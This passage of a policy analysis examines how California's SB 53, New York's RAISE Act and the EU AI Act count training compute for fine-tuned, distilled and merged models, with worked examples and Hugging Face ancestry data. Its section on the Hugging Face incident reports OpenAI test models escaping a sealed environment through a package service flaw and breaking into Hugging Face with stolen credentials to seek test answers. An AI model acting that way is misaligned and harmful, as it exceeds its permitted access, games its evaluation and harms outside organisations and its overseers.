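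Wiener promised to try again the following year. SB 53, the law that California adopted, kept the figure of 10^26 operations but replaced the separate fine-tuning threshold with a rule that adds the compute used for later modifications to the original training compute.

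## SB 53 and the RAISE Act: adding later modifications to the original training run

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, has a single compute threshold. Any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier model". The statutory definition, which the California Department of Technology reprints, counts compute from both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications".

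If Meta added 7 × 10^25 operations to the 3.8 × 10^25 behind Llama 3.1-405B, the total would be 1.08 × 10^26 and Meta would have a frontier model. If another company downloaded Llama and did the same training, the total would be the same, but that company would probably have no duties.

### A company that improves its own model

A company that keeps training its own model adds the compute from every round to one running total. The definition sets no time limit and no minimum size, so splitting a long run into short ones does not lower the total. The word "material" may exempt trivial changes, but those would hardly affect the total.

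Crossing the threshold still takes a lot of fine-tuning. Starting from Llama 3.1-405B, Meta would have to repeat fine-tuning on the scale of DeepSeek-R1's about 365 times, using the higher estimate of R1's compute.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, and the compute it "intends to use" counts, so the law can apply before the model exists. This works when the developer has planned how much compute the run will use. But a self-improvement loop may have no planned end, and a developer who intends to stop when the gains run out can't know at the start whether the total will exceed 10^26 operations. The law would then apply only once the developer had used that much compute or decided to use it.

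The definition is less clear about which operations belong in the total. It counts "computing for" fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. On a broad reading, this includes the inference that produces the training material, since the model has to generate answers before reinforcement learning can happen. On a narrow reading, it includes only the operations that update the weights. If Alibaba ran the amplification loop described earlier on Qwen2.5-32B, the total would pass 10^26 after about 1,500 rounds on the broad reading and about 100,000 on the narrow one.

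Scaffold changes almost certainly don't add to the training-compute total, but scaffolds matter more once a model is over the threshold. The copy of the statute in AGORA excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A company assessing its frontier model's risks therefore can't ignore what the model could do inside an agent.

SB 53 also has a second test for modified models that doesn't use compute. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. This test could cover a short round of fine-tuning that greatly improves a model but adds few operations to the total. But the developer chooses the standard, and the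 test applies only to models already over 10^26 operations.

### Someone else's model

The definition of a frontier model includes modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", without requiring that the same developer made the earlier model. If another company modifies Llama using 7 × 10^25 operations, the result therefore seems to be a frontier model. But most of the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which SB 53 defines as a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the frontier-model definition specifies.

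The compute requirement can be read in two ways when someone modifies an existing model. On the own-compute reading, the modifier must personally have used more than 10^26 operations. On the whole-ancestry reading, the original training run also counts toward the modifier's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes that run.

| Who does what | Total along the ancestry | Modifier's own compute | Frontier developer, own-compute reading | Frontier developer, whole-ancestry reading |
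|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta adds 7 × 10^25 to Llama 3.1-405B | 1.08 × 10^26 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Another company adds 7 × 10^25 to Llama | 1.08 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Another company adds 1.1 × 10^26 to Llama | 1.48 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Two unrelated companies each add 4 × 10^25 to Llama, one after the other | 1.18 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 each | Neither | The second |
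| A student adds 10^19 to an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^19 | No | Yes |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the count as cumulative, covering initial training and later modifications, but that describes the model and leaves open who is responsible for it. The own-compute reading seems better. If the original run counted toward a modifier's total, the words about what "the person has used" would have almost no effect, and a student with a few dollars of computing time could become a frontier developer. The instructions for the yearly review also support this reading, since they describe the category as developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

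Under the own-compute reading, though, the frontier model in the second row of the table oddly has no frontier developer, because Meta and the company that modified Llama each used less than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 didn't cover this case either, but it made the original developer of a covered model responsible for small modifications by others. SB 53 has no category for derivative models.

SB 53 counts making a model available for modification as deploying it, and requires the company to address the foreseeable catastrophic risks of deployment. A company that publishes the weights of a frontier model should therefore arguably include fine-tuning by third parties in its risk assessment. This obligation is much looser than the one in SB 1047 that publishers of open weights objected to.

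The revenue test narrows the law further. A frontier developer of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only a large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also publish a safety framework. A start-up with little revenue that spends $70 million on a run of 10^26 operations would have only the lighter duties. On the own-compute reading, a supermarket chain with billions in revenue that fine-tunes Llama would have no duties, because the revenue test applies only to frontier developers.

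The revenue test combines the revenue of affiliated companies, but the definition of a frontier developer has no similar provision for their compute. Two subsidiaries that each put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model could argue that neither had crossed the threshold. A court might well reject that as a sham, but the drafters could have ruled it out by adding a few words.

### Distilled and merged models

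The definition doesn't cover distillation well. When a company trains a small model on a large model's answers, it isn't modifying the large model, so the large model's training compute probably doesn't count toward the small model's total. For example, when DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5-32B, the new model's total included the compute from Alibaba's original training and DeepSeek's much smaller fine-tuning, but not the compute used to train V3 and R1.

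A developer could therefore train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and release a distilled version that falls below 10^26 operations. The developer would still be a frontier developer because of the large model, but the distilled version would not be a frontier model.

The definition refers to "the original training run", but a merged model has at least two. If a company averages the weights of two models that it trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each, the merged model's total is either 6 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations, depending on whether one or both runs count. Only the second figure crosses the threshold.

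The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of those if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. This would have stopped a company from escaping the law by releasing a large, expensively distilled copy.

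The RAISE Act's $5 million threshold would have missed cheap distillation. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, while DeepSeek's distillation into Qwen would have cost less than $12,000, including the fine-tuning data. The Act also defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one. Ord's cycle of amplification and distillation trains a new model of the same size, so it would not have met the definition however much it cost.

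Amendments in March 2026 aligned New York's definition with California's. The amended version, effective 1 January 2027, keeps the 10^26 figure, counts later modifications along with the original training run, and has no cost tests. Because this definition depends only on the number of operations, a distilled model now appears to be covered only if its own total exceeds 10^26, regardless of which model it was distilled from.

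Dropping the cost tests widened the law to include cheap training runs just above 10^26 operations, which the original Act would not have covered, but removing the rule for distilled models narrowed it. For self-improvement, the loss of the distillation rule probably matters more, because a developer can repeat distillation many times and few companies train at 10^26.

Illinois's SB 315 uses nearly the same definition as California's law and leaves the same uncertainty about modified and distilled models. It also requires independent audits, but only of large frontier developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

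### Which models are over the threshold

It has been hard to establish which models SB 53 covers. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* states that no current model meets the threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. It also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. These statements conflict, because a company has to train a frontier model, or start training one, to be a frontier developer. The claimed gap of several orders of magnitude also conflicts with the public compute figures for Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-5, which are below the threshold but within a factor of three of it.

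The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave a more plausible account in October 2025. It reported estimates that a few models were above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other large developers to follow soon. It also warned that more efficient training could produce more capable and riskier models below the threshold. One example was DeepSeek, whose latest models were below 10^26 but were far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models in US government tests.

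Anthropic's statements suggest that most of its models have stayed below the threshold despite the expected growth in training compute. In March 2025, the company told the programmer and writer Simon Willison that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger (Willison, 2025). In December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some frontier models, had used less than 10^26 operations.

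McCandlish, who knows the figures, disclosed that Anthropic's own products fall outside a definition that was supposed to cover them. This is the clearest evidence that the threshold no longer identifies the most capable models. Better training methods or distillation from larger models could explain why.

A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations can make Anthropic a frontier developer, so the disclosure doesn't mean the company is exempt from the law. But several duties, including publishing a transparency report at release, apply only to models that meet the legal definition of a frontier model. A company could publish a full report for one large model and have none of these duties for a smaller model that performs just as well.

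The disclosure also shows how much the state depends on what companies choose to reveal. According to Mission Local, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at an August 2026 hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### The Hugging Face incident

The hearing followed a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models ran in an environment sealed except for a service that fetched software packages from outside.

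The models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, apparently to look for the answers to the test. The attack took more than 17,000 automated actions. Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own test. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

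McCandlish says that California's November report describes this incident as outside SB 53's scope. State officials had reached a similar conclusion by the August hearing, where a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. KQED explains this threshold in terms of the type of incident, not training compute. A company must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

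The models' behavior matched SB 53's list of dangerous conduct fairly well. According to the California Assembly analysis of the bill, that list includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it also involves harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the attack on Hugging Face did far less harm than that.

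The incident is therefore weak evidence for a lower compute threshold. The same limits on reporting would have applied with a threshold of 10^25 operations or no compute threshold. The current threshold might have been a second obstacle to reporting if the models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI doesn't publish how much compute it used.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company defined those incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The proposal would cover an attack like this one, but not a modified model whose training compute falls below 10^26 operations.

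Despite the limits of SB 53, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that its products lacked adequate safeguards, according to Holtzclaw (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*.

### California's proposals and the yearly review

Two days later, California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Newsom had commissioned from the agency and outside experts. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the report and lists much stronger measures than those in SB 53. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency.

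Setting standards for every developer would be a large change from a law with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Applying those standards would not require working out whether the compute used to train an original model counts toward a modified version. But the state would need to decide who counts as an AI company. The term obviously covers a firm that trains models for sale, but it is less clear whether it covers researchers who spend $14 fine-tuning a downloaded model and put the result online, and if it does, what standards they could reasonably meet.

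The report also proposes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the summary describes as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Read literally, that definition excludes most of the systems researchers have built so far. People wrote SEAL's test questions, the Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its underlying model, and people designed the training procedure even for Absolute Zero. A cap that applied only once people had no part in the process would take effect very late.

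A looser definition would cover too much, because developers already use models to write training data and choose among training methods. The state would need to specify how much of the work a model may do and have a way to test it. Unlike a compute threshold, a cap would target the process itself, so a developer could not avoid it merely by running a loop on a small model.

These are still only recommendations. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature on them in January.

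SB 53 has its own, slower procedure for change. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The definition of frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If McCandlish is right about the Claude models, the current definition does not meet that standard.

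The department must weigh criteria such as early notice for developers and outside verification, which favor a threshold based simply on the number of operations. Counting later modifications makes both harder, because a developer may not know at the start how much fine-tuning it will do, and outsiders rarely see the records. Testing what the model can do would serve the law's aim better, but the developer couldn't run the test until the model existed.

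Under the final law, the department can't change the threshold itself and instead sends a report to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the threshold from 2027, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's decisions may still matter elsewhere. New York and Illinois have already followed California's wording.

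### The dispute over 10^25

The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the law's purposes. A federal threshold could therefore change California's. Congress has not adopted one, but Anthropic has proposed 10^25 operations for large developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says the proposal would burden smaller companies.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides' different figures for how much compute frontier training runs use. If frontier models are usually well above 10^26, the existing threshold already covers them, and lowering it would mostly add models from companies further behind. If many frontier models are below 10^26, as McCandlish says of Anthropic's, lowering the threshold would add models from the largest companies that it currently misses.

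Published figures for training compute support a lower threshold, at least if the aim is to cover the leading models. Llama 3.1-405B was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably also falls in that range, since $30 million buys about 4 × 10^25 operations at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price. A 10^25 threshold also already applies to companies that sell these models in Europe.

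Sacks's objection depends mostly on what "large" means. If the proposal used a revenue test like California's, a company with annual revenue under $500 million would have no new duties, whatever it trained. Without such a test, the objection would be much stronger, because more start-ups can afford a training run of 10^25 operations than one of 10^26.

A lower threshold would still miss most of the small-scale improvement described so far, including that of DeepSeek-R1 and the olympiad-winning gpt-oss-120b. If the law counts only the compute that developers use themselves, someone unconnected to the original developer could repeat R1's training dozens of times without reaching that threshold.

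Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would make it much more important whether a company that modifies a model must count the original training run. Llama 3.1-405B is below the American threshold, and a small amount of fine-tuning can't push it over on either reading of SB 53. At 10^25, the model would exceed the threshold before anyone downloaded it. On the whole-ancestry reading, an insurance company with enough revenue could then become a large frontier developer by training Llama to sort claims. On the own-compute reading, the same company could use nearly 10^25 operations of its own to make Llama much more capable and still have no obligations as a large frontier developer. A federal law that copied California's wording at the lower threshold would leave the courts to choose between these readings.

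## The EU AI Act: the one-third rule for modified models

The European Union already applies a 10^25 threshold, and the European Commission has specified when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result, which California's wording leaves open. The company usually becomes responsible only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. Anyone who stays below a third normally has no duties as a model provider, even if a dozen others have already modified the same model.

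### What crossing 10^25 means

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that the model will cross it. It must also test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Providers that publish a model's weights have the same duties.

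A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that standard rises as models improve. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), prefer a fairly stable standard, because otherwise a model such as Llama 3.1-405B could lose its classification when better models appeared, without becoming any safer.

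When a company keeps training its own model, the compute adds up much as it does in California. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model's lifecycle, and expects the provider to keep tracking the total compute after release. If Alibaba kept improving Qwen2.5-32B, the model would reach the threshold after another 6.5 × 10^24 operations.

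### When a modifier becomes a provider

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, notes that the Act doesn't settle who must comply when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. The Commission filled this gap in its July 2025 guidelines. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

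They make a modifier the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is:

- modification compute > 1/3 × training compute of the original model

A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed number instead.

| Original model | Replacement threshold |
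|---|---|
| In the systemic-risk class | One-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Any other general-purpose model | One-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites an Epoch AI count of at least 201 such models.

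The replacement thresholds are nearly always stricter than those based on the original model's actual training compute, because they are set as if the model had only just reached its class. The threshold for modifying Qwen2.5-32B is a third of its training compute, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If Alibaba had not disclosed its training figures and nobody could estimate them, the threshold would be 35 times lower. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out the original figure, but the publisher may have no duty to tell them. The Act requires technical documentation to include the compute used, but it exempts publishers of most freely licensed open-weight models outside the systemic-risk class from providing that documentation.

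A new provider's duties depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the modifier must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the data it added and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. These duties cover only the modification, and the open-source exemption can remove some of them. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties.

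The improvements described earlier each used far less than a third of the original model's training compute. Someone would have to repeat s1's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B about 255,000 times to reach that threshold. Based on the higher estimate of R1's compute, an outside company that repeated R1's training on DeepSeek-V3 would become a provider on the seventh repetition. DeepSeek, as V3's original provider, would instead add R1's compute to V3's total.

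### Which inference counts as training

The EU's compute thresholds don't count inference used to run a finished model, but they can count inference used to generate training data. The common claim that compute thresholds ignore inference is therefore only partly true of the EU. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward cumulative compute, and the annex to the Commission's guidelines gives the details.

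| Computation | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose weights the new model reuses or merges | Yes |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate reward model | No |
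| Testing the model for evaluation only | No |

If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the developer must count the compute used to generate all 100. This supports Ord's reading of the Act. If Alibaba ran the amplification loop on Qwen2.5-32B and kept the solutions private, the model would therefore cross 10^25 FLOP after about 100 rounds, not 6,800.

Publishing the solutions might restore the higher number. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. That makes sense for a company like DeepSeek, which found answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages it had collected. But the exclusion has no exception for a developer that generated the data itself, so read literally, it would let Alibaba put every round's solutions online and count only the weight updates. A court might not accept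 this, since the Commission's reason doesn't apply to a company that knows where its data came from.

If a small model is distilled by training on private answers from Llama 3.1-405B, the compute used to generate those answers counts toward the small model's total, but Llama's own training compute does not. Hacker and Holweg argue that a model distilled from one above a threshold should be treated as having the same capabilities unless there is evidence against it. For merged models, the compute behind all the merged weights counts, which makes the rule clearer than California's.

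The annex also excludes experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". In a self-improvement loop, software may use the lessons instead. SEAL's software used the results from 500 discarded models to train the main one, so the compute used for those 500 models probably counts toward 10^25. The compute an AI agent uses to search for a better fine-tuning recipe might count too.

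Rewriting a scaffold adds nothing to the compute counted under the one-third rule, because the Act treats the scaffold as part of an AI system, not the model. The April 2025 draft guidelines, in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), explicitly excluded scaffolding. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

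Less inference seems to count when someone modifies another company's model. The guidelines define training compute in two ways. The broad definition in the table applies when deciding whether a model belongs to the systemic-risk class. For other models, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. If this narrow definition governs the one-third test for an ordinary model, an outside company running the amplification loop on Qwen2.5-32B would become a provider only after about 1,200 rounds, compared with 18 under the broad definition. The 1,200 rounds would use 7.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly eight times the systemic-risk threshold, almost all of them on inference. The Commission could avoid this result by applying the test based on the class of the modified model instead of the original, but the guidelines don't specify which to use.

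### Eight modifiers and no new provider

The rule has a further gap when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. Eight unrelated companies then improve it, each starting from the previous one's version and publishing the result. Each uses 9 × 10^23 operations on weight updates, or 30 percent of the original compute. Each company's compute would cost about $630,000 at Heim and Koessler's price and is roughly five times the higher estimate for R1. The April draft had different rules.

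| Step | Total compute along the ancestry | July 2025 guidelines | April 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.0 × 10^24 | Ordinary duties | Ordinary duties |
| First modifier | 3.9 × 10^24 | No duties | Ordinary duties for the modification |
| Second to sixth modifiers | 4.8 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 | No duties | Ordinary duties for each modification |
| Seventh modifier | 9.3 × 10^24 | No duties | Ordinary duties for the modification |
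| Eighth modifier | 1.02 × 10^25 | No duties | Systemic-risk duties for the whole model |

The eighth version crosses 10^25, but none of the modifiers has to document its work or notify the Commission. The original provider doesn't have to count the compute others added, so its total stays at 3 × 10^24.

Article 51 applies to the compute used to train a model, whoever used it, and the annex includes the compute used to train any reused weights. The eighth version should therefore be in the systemic-risk class. But the duties of that class fall on the model's provider, and under the one-third rule, the eighth modifier isn't a provider. SB 53 can similarly produce a frontier model without a frontier developer.

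The chain could be even shorter, because the guidelines don't define the "original model" when several parties have modified a model in turn. If it means the version each modifier downloaded, the one-third threshold rises with every modification. If each modifier added 30 percent to the compute of the version they downloaded, the model's total would cross 10^25 FLOP on the fifth modification.

The April draft would have covered the eighth modifier through a rule that added the original and modification compute together. If the sum exceeded 10^25 and the modifier knew or should have known the original figure, the modifier had to assess the risks of the whole model. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed those risks before, because the original model was below the threshold. Hacker and Holweg approved of the draft rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the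 heavier duties by dividing the work. The final guidelines contain neither the rule nor an explanation for dropping it.

The draft would also have left a record of the earlier steps. It imposed the ordinary duties on anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 operations to modify a model, and each company in the chain used 300 times that. By the eighth step, there would have been seven sets of documents to help work out the total, though the open-source exemption could have removed some of them.

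The Commission could still argue that the eighth modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, since the one-third threshold is only indicative, or it could designate the model as a systemic risk on other grounds. Either way, it would first have to find the model. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal analysis, also lists fine-tuning along the value chain among the loopholes companies could use to avoid regulation.

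### Fixed numbers and shares

The draft used absolute thresholds for modifications, while the final guidelines use a relative one. The difference is clearer in a second chain that starts from Llama 3.1-405B, where each company again adds 30 percent, now 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Chain from 3 × 10^24 | Chain from Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| More than one-third of the original | Covers nobody | Covers nobody |
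| More than 3 × 10^21 per modification | Covers everyone | Covers everyone |
| More than 3 × 10^24 per modification | Covers nobody | Covers everyone |
| More than 10^25 in total | Covers the eighth modifier | Covers everyone |

The relative rule gives the same result at both scales, which is odd for a law meant to get stricter as risk increases. A company can add up to 1.3 × 10^25 operations to Llama without becoming a provider, which is more than the amount of training compute that alone triggers the Act's presumption of systemic risk. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 6.7 × 10^25, about what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The draft's threshold of 3 × 10^24 for models in the systemic-risk class would have applied to both modifications.

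The Commission chose a relative rule because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The 6ND formula shows what this means. If a modifier trains all N parameters of a model on d tokens, and the original training used D tokens, then:

- modification compute / original compute = 6Nd / 6ND = d / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier exceeds the threshold if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. For Qwen2.5-32B, the threshold is 6 trillion tokens, and s1 used 23.5 million.

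A relative rule is therefore fair between large and small models, as the Commission intended, but not between models trained on different amounts of data. The guidelines' examples include a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens and a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion. A modifier would need 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold with the smaller model and only 4 trillion with the larger. Small, heavily trained models also need the least compute to use in self-improvement loops, and the rule lets modifiers train them on the most additional data before any duty applies.

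Absolute thresholds are simpler, since a modifier needs to know only its own compute, but someone has to keep them up to date. Between April and July 2025 the Commission raised its figure for general-purpose models from 10^22 to 10^23, after deciding that some of the models it had used to set the lower figure were research projects the Act wasn't meant to cover. The draft's threshold of 3 × 10^21 was about a third of the lower figure, so it would have gone up tenfold before it applied.

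Adding up the compute used for the original model and every later modification works best for this chain, but each modifier has to know how much compute was used before. The guidelines accept training-compute estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, so in a chain like this one, the error in the original figure could be as large as the compute used for a whole modification.

None of these rules measures what a modification achieved. R1 scored twice as high as V3 on the 2024 AIME, and the additional training took at most 5 percent of the compute used to train V3. A company could become a provider by using 40 percent of the original model's training compute on a run that failed.

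### Why a third

The Commission bases the figure on an "expectation" that a modification of this size will change a model significantly. Authorities and companies that build on the model would then need new documentation, and the modifier would probably have used enough new data to raise copyright questions. For systemic-risk models, the Commission also argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks.

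These are good reasons for having a threshold, but not for setting it at one third. The guidelines cite no experiments to support that figure. SB 1047's June 2024 draft used a quarter, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* suggests 15 percent. The argument about foreseeing risks would also support a much lower figure when the original provider has published the model's weights, because the provider can't see any of the modifications others make.

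The Commission acknowledges that "few modifications" may currently meet the criterion, and calls it "primarily forward-looking". In April, the AI Office had gone further, writing that it assumed no outside company's modification had yet significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the high threshold is a benefit because it lets the "vast majority" of developers build on existing models without taking on a provider's duties. The most Heim and Koessler had seen, outside one robotics model, was 14 percent, which is less than half of the one-third the rule requires.

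Hacker and Holweg object that even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behavior for the worse, so a small amount of compute doesn't prove that a modification is minor. Their example is a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the company doesn't count as a provider, nobody has to assess the new model, because the original provider had no part in the change. They argue from this that at least some modifiers must count as providers, but under the one-third rule, still nobody has to assess such a model if the fine-tuning used less than a third of the original model's training compute.

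They would keep the one-third test and add "consequence scanning", a structured check for harms that a modification might cause. A modifier would become a provider if it failed either test. This would cover small but dangerous changes, including those that use no training compute, such as connecting a model to documents from a nuclear oversight agency. But modifiers would run the check themselves, and a company that found a major risk would be giving itself new legal duties.

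The Commission's existing test of "significant change" could in principle cover the same cases. But *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission will judge what is significant case by case, so a modifier below one-third can't be sure whether it counts as a provider. In practice, one-third may well be a firm cutoff, because the FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed it and doesn't mention other significant changes.

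The Commission had another approach available, which was to measure how much a modification changed a model's behavior, either directly or through proxies such as compute. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues proposed this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

### Enforcement without a revision

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1-405B, have until August 2027 to comply.

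The thresholds have not changed. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the 10^25 figure when technical progress makes this necessary. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect in July, did not change the figure. The guidelines provide for a review as soon as experience or technology makes it necessary, but in May 2026 their official page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered only the original version.

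Most of the pressure to update the threshold comes from the number of models above it, so an update would probably raise it. Raising it to 10^26 operations would match the American laws and leave the Commission fewer models to supervise. Llama 3.1-405B would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the chain that started at 3 × 10^24 operations would need 108 modifiers instead of eight to reach the threshold.

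## Tracing model ancestry on Hugging Face so that compute can be added up

California and the EU both add the compute from later training to that of a model's original run, at least in some cases. Applying such a rule requires knowing which models a model descends from and how much compute went into each change. For open-weight models, the obvious place to look is Hugging Face, the largest public store of them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports a count of 2.9 million models there.

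### Labels and family trees

Anyone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can add a "base model" label that names the model it came from. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these labels for 1.86 million models and joined them into family trees. The labels distinguish four kinds of descendant:

- fine-tuned models
- adapters, which are small sets of added weights that work alongside the original ones
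- quantized models, which store the weights less precisely to save memory
- merged models

One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Only two of the 18 have descendants of their own.

Most families seem to be wide and shallow like this one. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links but only 10,965 unbroken lines of four fine-tuned generations. A few families reach nearly 40 generations.

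A long chain of fine-tuning runs adds much to a model's total compute only if the individual runs used a lot of compute. Forty runs the size of s1's would barely change Qwen2.5-32B's total, while 40 the size of DeepSeek-R1's, by the higher estimate, would take DeepSeek-V3 just past the European threshold. The two family trees would look the same because the labels don't include compute.

### What the records leave out

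Many models have no usable record of their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 152,246 models, including every model with at least one user "like" and the ancestors those models listed. Only 39,942 of them, about 26 percent, could be linked to an identifiable training dataset, even counting datasets listed by an ancestor. Base-model labels can be missing too, and Laufer and colleagues warn that many models may be related without a recorded link. But some unlabeled models were trained from scratch and have no parent, so it's unclear how many labels are missing.

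*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models and people who use them about the obstacles to tracing a model's ancestry. The most common obstacle was an undocumented base model, which 40.0 percent of publishers and 45.3 percent of users reported. When a base model is stated, both groups check it by looking at its metadata and reputation rather than by technical inspection, so a false label could easily go unnoticed.

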